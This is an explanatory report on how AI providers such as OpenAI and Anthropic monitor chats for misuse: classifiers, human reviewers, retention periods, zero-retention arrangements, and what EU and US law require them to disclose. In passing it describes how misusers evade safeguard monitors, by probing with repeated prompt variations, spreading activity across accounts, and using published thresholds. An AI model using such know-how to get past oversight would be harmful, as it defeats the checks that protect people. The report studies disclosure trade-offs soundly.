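# What AI users should be told about misuse monitoring of their conversations

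## What do AI providers monitor, and what could they tell users about it?

In misuse monitoring, the company that runs an AI model (the provider) checks conversations and account activity for violations of its rules or the law. Providers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft (Copilot) receive everything their users type. They look for planned violence, weapons development, hacking and sexual material involving children, among other things. Software does most of the checking, and staff read some of what it flags. Depending on what staff find, the provider may warn the user, close the account or go to the police.

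Users know about misuse monitoring mostly from what providers tell them, and providers have a reason to be careful about what they disclose. An author who asks ChatGPT about poisons for a detective story can read the same help page as someone planning a real poisoning. Information that helps the author judge what is safe to type, or contest a mistaken ban, may also help the poisoner work out what to avoid. How much it helps each of them depends on what the provider reveals, which depends on how the monitoring works.

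### One conversation, from first message to last resort

Two OpenAI pages describe most of the monitoring process. *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) deals with violence, and *Transparency & content moderation* (updated 4 May 2026) deals with rule-breaking in general. Suppose a novelist spends an evening asking ChatGPT how a character could get a gun into a courthouse.

Automated systems check her messages first. OpenAI names classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A classifier is an automated system that scores a message or conversation for signs of a given kind of misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models that are instructed or specially trained to detect particular types of violation. Microsoft's *Content detection* explains that hash-matching turns an image into a series of numbers that software can easily compare. It catches copies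 of pictures already known to be illegal, so it doesn't apply to a case that involves only text. A blocklist is a list of forbidden entries. Reasoning models are language models that work through a question in steps before answering, which lets them judge a whole conversation against a written rule. Reports from other people can also start the process, for instance when a reader objects to a chat that a user has shared.

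Providers run their most capable tools on only some messages. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abuse detection on online platforms, explains that large reasoning models are often too slow and expensive to run on everything, so platforms keep them for grey areas, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, that smaller and faster models misjudge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise describes a system that combines lightweight checks with stronger ones. The system used a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier and refused one in 2,000 real requests.

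If a check finds something, it flags the message, conversation or account as possibly involving misuse. Most flags are probably wrong. For example, if one in 100,000 of 100 million conversations involved real planning of harm, there would be 1,000 such conversations. A classifier that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of the rest would raise 990 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in fifty would be right. These figures are invented (the 0.05 per cent is borrowed from Anthropic's refusal rate), but most flags will be wrong whenever real misuse is much rarer than false alarms. Neither of the two OpenAI pages gives an error rate.

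Next, staff or contractors read the flagged material and decide what to do. In its April account, OpenAI says trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. The novelist's earlier messages about chapter twelve should help her here. Reviewers' access is limited, and they have a duty of confidentiality. A reviewer can find a violation or a possible risk of violence, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. If the reviewer dismisses her case, neither OpenAI page provides for telling her that anybody read her messages.

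It isn't clear how many flags reach a person. The April page seems to say that reviewers assess every one, while the May page says staff "may review" flagged content. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes the typical response to problematic content in ChatGPT as a warning or a blocked answer, and doesn't mention a person reading the content at that stage. The most likely reading is that software handles most flags and people review the cases that could lead to more serious consequences.

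OpenAI can respond to violations with warnings, limits on sharing content, and limiting or ending access to its products. It weighs the severity of the violation, any earlier ones and legal requirements. On its help page, OpenAI says it reserves bans in ChatGPT for "a very limited set of circumstances". It is stricter about violence. On its April page, it promises zero tolerance for help with violent acts and immediate loss of access once staff establish a bannable offence. Such a ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, and notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

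Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, divide the disclosure process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral to the authorities, and later use by prosecutors and courts. They apply contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the condition under which it moves. Under this theory, a change in any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification. Each stage after the conversation brings such a change. At detection, the purpose shifts from answering the user to looking for risk. At review, a person reads the text. At referral, the police receive it, and in court the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing it. A user might accept automated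 scanning but object strongly to a stranger reading the same words, so a notice that mentions only "monitoring" leaves out most of what a user might care about.

### Why detection needs a memory

The novelist's case is easy in one respect, because everything relevant to it is in a single conversation. But providers increasingly rely on account-level detection, which finds misuse from patterns across many conversations or linked accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work, and larger operations such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Any single request from these campaigns may look ordinary.

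Providers use different monitoring methods. Microsoft's documentation for business customers describes scoring a customer's use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to break the safeguards raise the score. Anthropic's researchers use hierarchical summarisation, which first summarises each prompt together with its answer. Anthropic uses the results to direct reviewers to users who may be causing harm. A separate Anthropic system, Clio, groups conversations from many users to show broad trends.

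OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that a model writes in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them to answer more cautiously in later conversations. So far they concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in harm-to-others cases that ran over several conversations improved by 52 per cent, and the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That score is good, but a note could still be wrong about somebody, and the announcement describes no way for users to see the notes about them.

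All of this requires someone to keep some data. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's point that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some data over time. Comparing today's request with last week's requires an archive, while checking each message as it passes does not.

The requirement conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for approved business customers under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to require temporary storage for everyone using its most capable models, including ZDR customers. In August, OpenAI began testing a different approach, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption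 keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search it for patterns, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text. Anthropic has since moved somewhat in the same direction. Its *Covered Models* announces an option for customers to hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, with a phased start in autumn 2026.

Short phrases therefore no longer describe data handling accurately. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read the content, but software searches an archive of it for misuse. In the version where customers hold the archive, "We don't keep your data" would be correct about OpenAI but misleading about whether the archive exists. Even under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for staff to check and report.

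### Other reasons to open a chat

Providers also read conversations to improve their models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading developers' privacy policies, found that Google's and OpenAI's policies discuss using people to review chats for training. These reviewers may well be reading ordinary chats, such as one about recipes. Users often confuse this review with misuse monitoring because they tend to encounter both only on the same settings page.

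Opting out of training does not turn off monitoring, and a provider may still use some conversations to improve its models. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API, the programming interface through which businesses build on its models, since March 2023 unless customers opt in. But by default it logs API use for abuse monitoring, and those logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lets users opt out of training but makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic may still use those conversations to improve its detection of harmful content and for safety research.

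Misuse monitoring also differs from answering a warrant or an emergency request, where the authorities already have a suspicion and the provider searches for what they want. With monitoring, the provider finds the conversation by its own criteria and decides whether to involve the police, which Cheon and colleagues call proactive referral. US law allows providers to do this in certain emergencies but does not require it. However, providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it.

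A provider's published count of government requests for data does not include cases that the provider itself reported to the police.

### Seven things a provider could disclose

Some of what a provider could reveal is general notice, information given to all users in advance. That covers the first five entries here:

1. that monitoring takes place;
2. the rules the provider enforces;
3. the kinds of method it uses;
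4. who may read conversations, and how long the provider keeps them;
5. the exact thresholds, signals and rules of detection;
6. what happened to this particular user, which is individual notice;
7. totals of flags, bans, appeals and reports, which is aggregate reporting.

For each, one can ask what an honest user gains from it and what a misuser gains.

The most basic thing a provider can disclose is that it monitors conversations. Anthropic tells users in its Usage Policy that a named team will carry out "detection and monitoring" (the policy is reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*). Honest users who know this can decide what to type, but they may also start to avoid lawful subjects because they feel watched, which is known as a chilling effect. Someone planning fraud learns very little, since careful criminals assume surveillance anyway, though the disclosure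 may deter him or send him to another service.

Published rules help honest users comply and give them a basis for contesting mistaken penalties. Misusers can also learn from them which requests to disguise. A provider probably can't avoid this and still have rules that people can follow, but a published rule against weapons development doesn't reveal how the provider detects violations.

The case for disclosing methods is more closely balanced. The novelist benefits from knowing that software makes the first judgement, that it sometimes gets it wrong, and that a person may review the context. An attacker who learns that a provider links accounts might change his approach or decide that a second account isn't worth the trouble. OpenAI evidently considers the risk of naming the categories acceptable, since both of its spring pages list them.

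For people with confidential information, the most useful thing to know may be who reads the chats and how long they are kept. Without that, a lawyer, a doctor or a company can't tell whether it is safe to paste in a client's file. Providers publish some of this information. Microsoft restricts human review to authorised employees, who work on secured computers and need a manager's approval for access. Anthropic logs each access, and reviewers cannot alter the log. The retention period also gives a misuser a rough idea of how long a pattern stays visible, but this is of limited value because providers can keep flagged material for longer.

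Of everything providers could disclose, exact thresholds and signals would help misusers most. People who misuse these services already probe safeguards by sending repeated requests and learning from the reactions what gets detected. A published threshold would give them that information without the effort or the risk of being flagged for probing. But disclosure would also let honest users see why the system stopped them, and let outside researchers check whether it treats some groups or subjects unfairly. Cheon and colleagues reviewed 27 public documents from six US companies and found that none of the companies disclosed the specific factual thresholds for a police referral.

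They propose that companies publish the factors that decide a referral, such as a target, a means, a time and signs of preparation, but keep the detection algorithm private. Microsoft already comes close to this by describing the factors in its scoring without giving numbers. Explaining "how detection works" can therefore mean disclosing the factors or disclosing the algorithm. Knowing that reviewers look for a named target gives a frightened user some idea of whether her conversation might be referred, and it tells an attacker far less than the score at which a classifier flags a conversation. An attacker could still use it, by leaving the target out. OpenAI describes its own criteria as flexible partly because users may not state the target, means or timing of an attack.

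Individual notice is the only item here whose timing matters as much as its content. A wrongly banned user cannot appeal effectively unless she knows that she was banned and why. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons. But the same notice could warn a guilty user to destroy evidence or change methods, a problem investigators call tipping off. Even a message about one blocked request gives feedback to someone who is probing the system. One possible compromise is to delay notice for a limited time to protect an investigation. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users about a police referral once the danger has passed.

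Published totals let the public judge how often a provider uses its power and whether appeals succeed, but they don't help an individual user with her own case. A misuser learns almost nothing from them unless the numbers are small enough to suggest that nobody is looking. Totals are only useful with context. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had given that figure without a baseline. It averages a little over two referrals a day, but readers can't tell whether that is a lot without the number of flags, reviews or earlier referrals. OpenAI's regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

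## What do providers tell users now?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that they monitor conversations and that people may read some of them. Most of the detail is in help articles and developer documentation, and it varies greatly by type of account. A company that buys access for its staff or its own product can learn what the provider stores, for how long and who may look at it, and under some arrangements it receives the monitoring alerts itself. A person with a ChatGPT or Claude account gets a more general description. In their articles on storing personal chats, neither provider promises to tell users if someone reads their chats.

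The main texts are OpenAI's help article on its consumer services, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the two companies' pages for business customers, and AWS's *Data retention*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to Claude models through its Bedrock service. In the table below, Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models, which have special storage rules. Modified Abuse Monitoring is an arrangement, similar to ZDR, that keeps a customer's text out of OpenAI's monitoring logs.

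| Service | Monitoring stated? | Human review stated? | Storage of flagged material | Notice to the person | Where the text appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, personal accounts | Yes | Yes, with four reasons | No fixed limit | OpenAI "may notify" users it penalises; no promise about review | Help articles |
| Anthropic: Claude, personal accounts | Yes | A named team monitors; the storage article doesn't mention readers | Chats up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Not mentioned in the storage article | Usage Policy and privacy help centre |
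| OpenAI: API, default terms | Yes | Only by implication | Up to 30 days, longer if the law or safety requires it | Not mentioned | Developer documentation |
| OpenAI: API with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring | Yes | For images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Only those images | Customer gets written notice if OpenAI withdraws the arrangement | Developer documentation |
| Anthropic: Covered Models, business customers | Yes | Yes, for example after a flag | Longer than the usual 30 days, with no limit given | Not mentioned | Help centre |
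| AWS: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | Yes | Yes, by AWS | Up to 30 days | Customer must switch storage on | Cloud documentation |

### A flagged chat in a personal account

OpenAI's consumer help article lists four reasons why staff or contractors may look at a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. OpenAI logs this access and asks users not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used". This is a fairly complete general notice of human review. The request about sensitive information may be the most useful part, because a lawyer or doctor can act on it without knowing anything about classifiers.

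OpenAI is vaguer about how long it keeps conversations. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her account or has to keep it "for security or legal reasons". It gives no upper limit for how long it keeps chats under the security exception. The novelist from the courthouse example could delete her conversation the same evening and not know whether OpenAI still had a copy a month later. Temporary chats, which don't appear in her history, may stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Banned users are treated differently. OpenAI lets the phone number of a deleted account be reused after 30 days, but only if it had not disabled the account for a violation.

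Anthropic does publish limits on how long it keeps flagged chats. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating the Usage Policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It erases deleted chats within 30 days but doesn't spell out whether this applies to chats it has already flagged. Deletion probably doesn't shorten the two years, because Anthropic says it may in all cases keep chats as necessary to combat violations. It also makes no exception for Incognito chats and promises only not to train on them.

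These periods are clear, but a user who doesn't know whether her chat was flagged can't tell whether Anthropic will keep it for 30 days or two years. An automated flag is enough to start the two-year period. Anthropic doesn't mention requiring a human to confirm the flag, or shortening the period if a reviewer later clears the chat. When real misuse is rare, most flags are probably wrong, so most of the chats that Anthropic keeps for two years may well be innocent.

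The seven-year period for scores is harder to justify on the information given. If Anthropic used both periods in full, it would hold a score for five years after erasing the conversation that produced it. If someone contested a ban in the fourth year, nobody might be able to check the score against the conversation.

Published retention periods also change. Anthropic's older *Data input controls and audit* gave 90 days for deleting ordinary consumer chats and ten years for material attached to user feedback. The feedback period is now five years, while the two-year and seven-year periods for flagged chats are unchanged.

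Providers may also judge an account on information that the user never typed. OpenAI says in its *EU privacy policy* that it receives information from "trusted security and safety partners", which helps it prevent fraud and abuse, but it doesn't name the partners there. A user who reads only about chat scanning would not guess that an outside company might have contributed to a decision about her.

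Google and Meta have acknowledged human review too, at least for some purposes. Google tells Gemini users in one line that humans review some saved chats, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). One line leaves little room to explain whether the reviewer is checking an answer's quality or investigating the user. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors on projects to personalise its AI could see certain personal information, in line with its published privacy policies and AI terms. Meta was describing work on training data, so its statement doesn't show what the company tells users about misuse monitoring. Microsoft is more specific about who may read flagged material, and describes secured computers and a manager's approval, but it wrote that account for business customers.

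### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

A September 2026 news story showed how easily people confuse these kinds of review. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, reported from leaked documents and real prompts that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes in whole conversations. Their job was to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, not to look for misuse. OpenAI wanted to use their feedback to improve the replies, for instance by making the chatbot less sycophantic.

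The contractors couldn't see usernames, and OpenAI tried to remove personal information before they saw the text, though it acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. Constantin adds that reviewers could see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. The filter for personal details is itself an AI model, and OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

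404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. The current consumer help article discloses this, listing model improvement as the last of four reasons for access. But it describes the readers as "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel, as well as trusted service providers". Few users would guess that this description fits hundreds of contractors.

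Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This is only one worker's impression, but it is plausible because OpenAI itself had trouble saying where the notice was.

For misuse monitoring, the more important problem is that the story could mislead users. Suppose a user reads it and opts out of model improvement. Contractors should then no longer rate her chats, but she may also believe that nobody can read them, although the opt-out doesn't affect misuse monitoring. Claude users could be confused in the same way. Anthropic reviews chats for model improvement only if the user has switched that setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first, according to Constantin.

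The reassurance about usernames doesn't carry over to misuse review either. A contractor who rates the tone of a reply doesn't need to know who asked, but a reviewer who investigates abuse may have to warn the user or close her account, so OpenAI must be able to connect the text to her. "Our reviewers can't see who you are" could be accurate for Project Lily and wrong for a misuse case. A notice that mentions "human review" without its purpose may lead users to think the promise covers both.

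It is easier for users to learn that people may read their chats than to learn what would prompt a review or what might follow, because the US companies that Cheon and colleagues examined do not disclose their specific thresholds for police referrals.

### OpenAI's terms for businesses

Companies that use OpenAI's models through the API get far more precise terms. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it creates abuse-monitoring logs for all API features by default and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also store conversations so that an app can resume them later, and OpenAI keeps those conversations until the developer deletes them.

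A customer can apply to have its content excluded from OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs through either Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR). Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the customer can still use every feature, including those that store data. ZDR also stops OpenAI's main text services from saving responses, even when the customer's software requests it. A company with Modified Abuse Monitoring could truthfully tell its users that OpenAI keeps their text out of the monitoring logs while OpenAI still stores their conversations elsewhere.

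OpenAI has to approve either arrangement. The customer then takes on part of the job of catching misuse, because it becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw both arrangements for particular models and particular customers, after telling the customer in writing. It describes two replacements:

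- With Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Automated systems can check it, but staff can't read it unless the law requires them to.
- With Safety Retention, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

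If a hospital group lost ZDR on a new model, OpenAI would store more of its text under Private Retention than under Safety Retention, because it may keep a sample of other requests as well as flagged content. However, people would not normally read any of it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI would keep only what the classifiers flagged, but an employee might read a patient's details. Which is better for patients depends on whether they mind more about their details being stored or about a stranger reading them.

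The written notice is the clearest promise of advance warning in either company's terms. But OpenAI gives no minimum period, so "in advance" could mean a month or a day. The notice also goes only to the customer, and OpenAI doesn't mention there the patients or employees whose words it would store. A letter announcing Safety Retention could tip off a suspect inside the customer's organisation. OpenAI evidently took that risk because it decided that business customers won't accept secret changes to their terms.

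OpenAI is trying to avoid the choice with Private Safety Processing, a system for searching customer-controlled archives that it previewed on 19 August 2026. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what such a search could catch, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one ask about remote access or what security tools can detect.

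OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an available control and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper for more on Private Retention. Customers who choose the ZDR version must set up their own storage.

The customer receives the full alerts, while OpenAI receives only their category and severity. The customer can investigate the alerts in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, share the relevant text with OpenAI. OpenAI may restrict a customer without having read the conversation. If the restriction is a mistake, the easiest way for the customer to prove it is to share the text it wanted to keep private.

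*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Tetali argues that encryption and related techniques can give stronger guarantees than a written policy because outsiders can audit them. Remote attestation, for example, lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it is running. That would help a bank's security team, but someone with a personal account would still depend on a written policy, since OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls don't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

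### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic at first did the opposite, requiring from 9 June 2026 that prompts and answers for Covered Models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Covered Models are those whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. The first were Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, and the latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were added on 9 November. The rule changed nothing for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Only business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) lost a protection they had before.

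Even here the wording is slightly inconsistent. Anthropic says in one help article that it keeps the data "for 30 days", but in its list of Covered Models it says "at least 30 days". Both pages allow longer storage after a flag, for a safety investigation, or when the law requires it. A compliance officer who has to record the retention period would probably want to know which version applies.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the requirement essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The requirement did cause trouble, much of it over how customers found out. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, a June report on the launch, described what happened to customers who used Claude through Amazon.

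Until then, Bedrock customers' text had stayed inside AWS, and companies had relied on that when they approved the service. To use Fable 5, they had to choose a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days, with human review. AWS released the setting in the same minute as the models, without giving security teams advance notice. Organisations could block the sharing everywhere, but AWS mentioned this only deep in its documentation. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, criticised AWS for promoting the new capability but not the control that blocked it.

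The change had practical consequences beyond privacy. Anthropic became another company with access to customers' data, so regulated firms had to amend contracts and update the lists of suppliers they give their own clients. According to one Reddit comment, a health company had a contract covering patient data with AWS and didn't know whether it could get one with Anthropic. In another, a German practitioner called the change a deal breaker. These comments are examples of the problems that arose and don't show how many customers had them.

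AWS now keeps Fable 5 and 5.1 data inside its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review it. AWS doesn't share the content with Anthropic, and the old sharing setting no longer sends anything. Customers who want these models must still switch storage on. If a customer who has chosen zero retention calls Fable 5, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error.

This gives stronger notice than a help article, because nobody at the customer's firm can start sending text to be stored until someone changes a setting. That person is likely to be an engineer, though, and at launch there was no settings page, only commands. Whether anyone else at the firm hears about the change depends on the engineer.

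On 1 September, with the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a compromise for business customers. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 of them, including the security chiefs of large US banks. Customers had repeatedly raised three objections. They worried that automated monitoring wouldn't meet their regulatory standards. They didn't want another company to hold their data, because they would have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. And they wanted any flagged conversation that a person had to read to be read by one of their own employees, already cleared to see legal papers or drug-safety reports.

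Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They also look for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details, which gives honest customers a reason to want the monitoring. The systems send flags directly to the customer's staff to handle, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

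The Stack pointed out at the launch that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can search. Customers now hold that data instead of Anthropic. OpenAI had previewed a similar system two weeks earlier, and competition may have influenced the timing, but a design that involved more than 100 customers can't have started in those two weeks.

The rollout is still in progress. Customers apply through a form, and Anthropic warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee access. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic says this affects only the storage and review of data. Its classifiers still check every incoming request, and it can withdraw the arrangement, for instance after misuse. An employee who hears "zero data retention" from her IT department could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody is monitoring.

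Under both companies' new systems, business customers learn when the software has flagged something, but people with personal accounts have no right to be told. The usual argument for silence is that a warning would help a guilty user. That argument is weaker for a vetted company, where the culprit is more likely to be one employee or a thief using the company's login. But employees may be less comfortable with the new arrangement, because the person reading their flagged conversations could now be a colleague in the security department instead of a stranger at Anthropic.

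### Using a model through someone else's app

All these terms reach only the company that signs the contract. Many people use AI models without an account at OpenAI or Anthropic, through an app that another company has built on the API. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) doesn't apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers such as these app makers. OpenAI's agreements with those customers govern that content instead, and the app's users aren't parties to them. The apps also don't have to disclose which model they use.

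Suppose a counsellor uses a note-taking app built on Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock. Her client's words go to the app company and then to AWS, which may store them for up to 30 days and let its staff read them, a condition set by Anthropic. The counsellor deals only with the app company. If she knows the app uses Claude, she might check Anthropic's help centre and find the two-year rule for flagged personal chats, which doesn't apply to her notes. The text that does apply is in AWS's developer documentation, between the commands for changing the setting.

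Even a diligent counsellor couldn't tell from public pages which protections apply, because that depends on whether the app company has arranged zero data retention (ZDR) or is on default terms. Anthropic lets some products built on Claude offer ZDR on the Fable models to their own eligible business customers, so two clinics using the same app could have different protection. Apps may also pass text to other companies. OpenAI tells developers that when a model connects to an outside tool, the company behind the tool applies its own storage rules.

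Providers can also inform users inside another company's product. In the directory where workplaces find add-ons for the messaging service Slack, the entry for Claude includes Anthropic's *Data retention policy*. It gives the retention periods of two years for flagged content and seven years for scores, and explains how to delete conversations by disconnecting one's Claude account. Someone choosing the add-on for herself can read this at about the time she decides to use it, but when an administrator installs it for a whole company, most of the staff may never open the directory.

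App companies are better placed than model providers to tell users about monitoring, because they know their users and the terms of their own contracts. Until recently, though, an app company under ZDR had little to pass on about any particular user. If it adopts one of the new systems, it will receive the alerts itself and have to decide whether to tell the person whose conversation triggered one. So far, only model providers have made that decision.

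## What does the law require providers to tell users?

EU law entitles users to most of the general notice that providers now give, and to some information that providers leave out. US law mostly lets providers choose what to disclose, but punishes them if their disclosures mislead people. Neither requires providers to volunteer that software flagged a user's conversation or that a person read it. In the EU, though, a user can ask, and a provider that bans her probably has to give reasons.

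### Data protection law in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU and handle their personal data, including chats tied to an account. Under Article 13, a company that collects data from someone must tell that person why it wants the data, its legal basis for using it, who will receive it, and how long the company will keep it. If the company can't give a period, it must give the criteria it will use to set one.

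Article 13 of the GDPR requires providers to state their purposes for processing personal data, so a provider that monitors chats for misuse has to say so. The article doesn't require it to describe its classifiers or say explicitly that a person may read a chat, although a regulator could argue that the GDPR's general duty of transparency does. Article 13 is more demanding about storage. Providers must say how long they will keep the data or, if that isn't possible, give the criteria that determine the period. OpenAI's open-ended security exception for deleted chats includes no such criteria. Anthropic's fixed limits for flagged chats are long, but they meet this duty better.

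Article 14 covers data that a company gets from someone else, such as the information OpenAI receives from its unnamed security partners. The company must normally tell the person within a month. It does not have to if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, which in effect covers cases where notice would tip the person off. Article 13 has no such exception, presumably because telling all users in advance that they are monitored is unlikely to spoil an investigation.

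In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, in which contractors rated real ChatGPT conversations without seeing usernames. On that reading, OpenAI had to tell users about the contractors when it collected the chats, even if the contractors could not identify the users.

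The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's rule on recipients closely matches the GDPR's, so the reasoning probably applies to the GDPR too. The ruling leaves open how specific the notice must be. Article 13 of the GDPR allows providers to name "categories of recipients", and OpenAI could argue that "trusted service providers" is a category.

Few cases have tested these duties on an AI provider. Italy's regulator, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and breached its duty to inform users. The alleged breaches included shortcomings in the privacy policy under Articles 12 and 13, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did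 the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision after considering only the first. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* describes that ground as procedural. The judge therefore didn't rule on whether OpenAI had told users enough, so the case is weak evidence for either side.

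### Asking whether someone read a chat

Article 15 of the GDPR lets EU users ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, along with the purposes, recipients and storage period. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic volunteers this information. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied Article 15 to a man who was both an employee and a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S and wanted to know who had looked at his customer records. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted them but, in most cases, not which employees had done so.

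If the novelist from the courthouse example lived in France, she could ask OpenAI whether its staff had read her chats, and OpenAI logs that access. She could also ask for any classifier scores linked to her account, since these are personal data too. OpenAI might refuse to hand over the scores because Article 15 doesn't allow a copy to harm other people's rights, including trade secrets. Refusing to say whether someone had read her chapter twelve would be harder to justify.

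If software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 22 normally entitles them to have a human review it, to put their case and to contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not disclose the algorithm itself. Cheon and colleagues propose a similar limit on disclosure for police referrals.

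It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a ban from a chatbot. If a reviewer has properly considered the case, software didn't decide it alone. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply if a reviewer approves nearly every ban that a classifier suggests. The ban must also affect the user significantly. Losing a source of recipes probably doesn't qualify, but a freelancer who loses an account with a year of work in it has a better argument.

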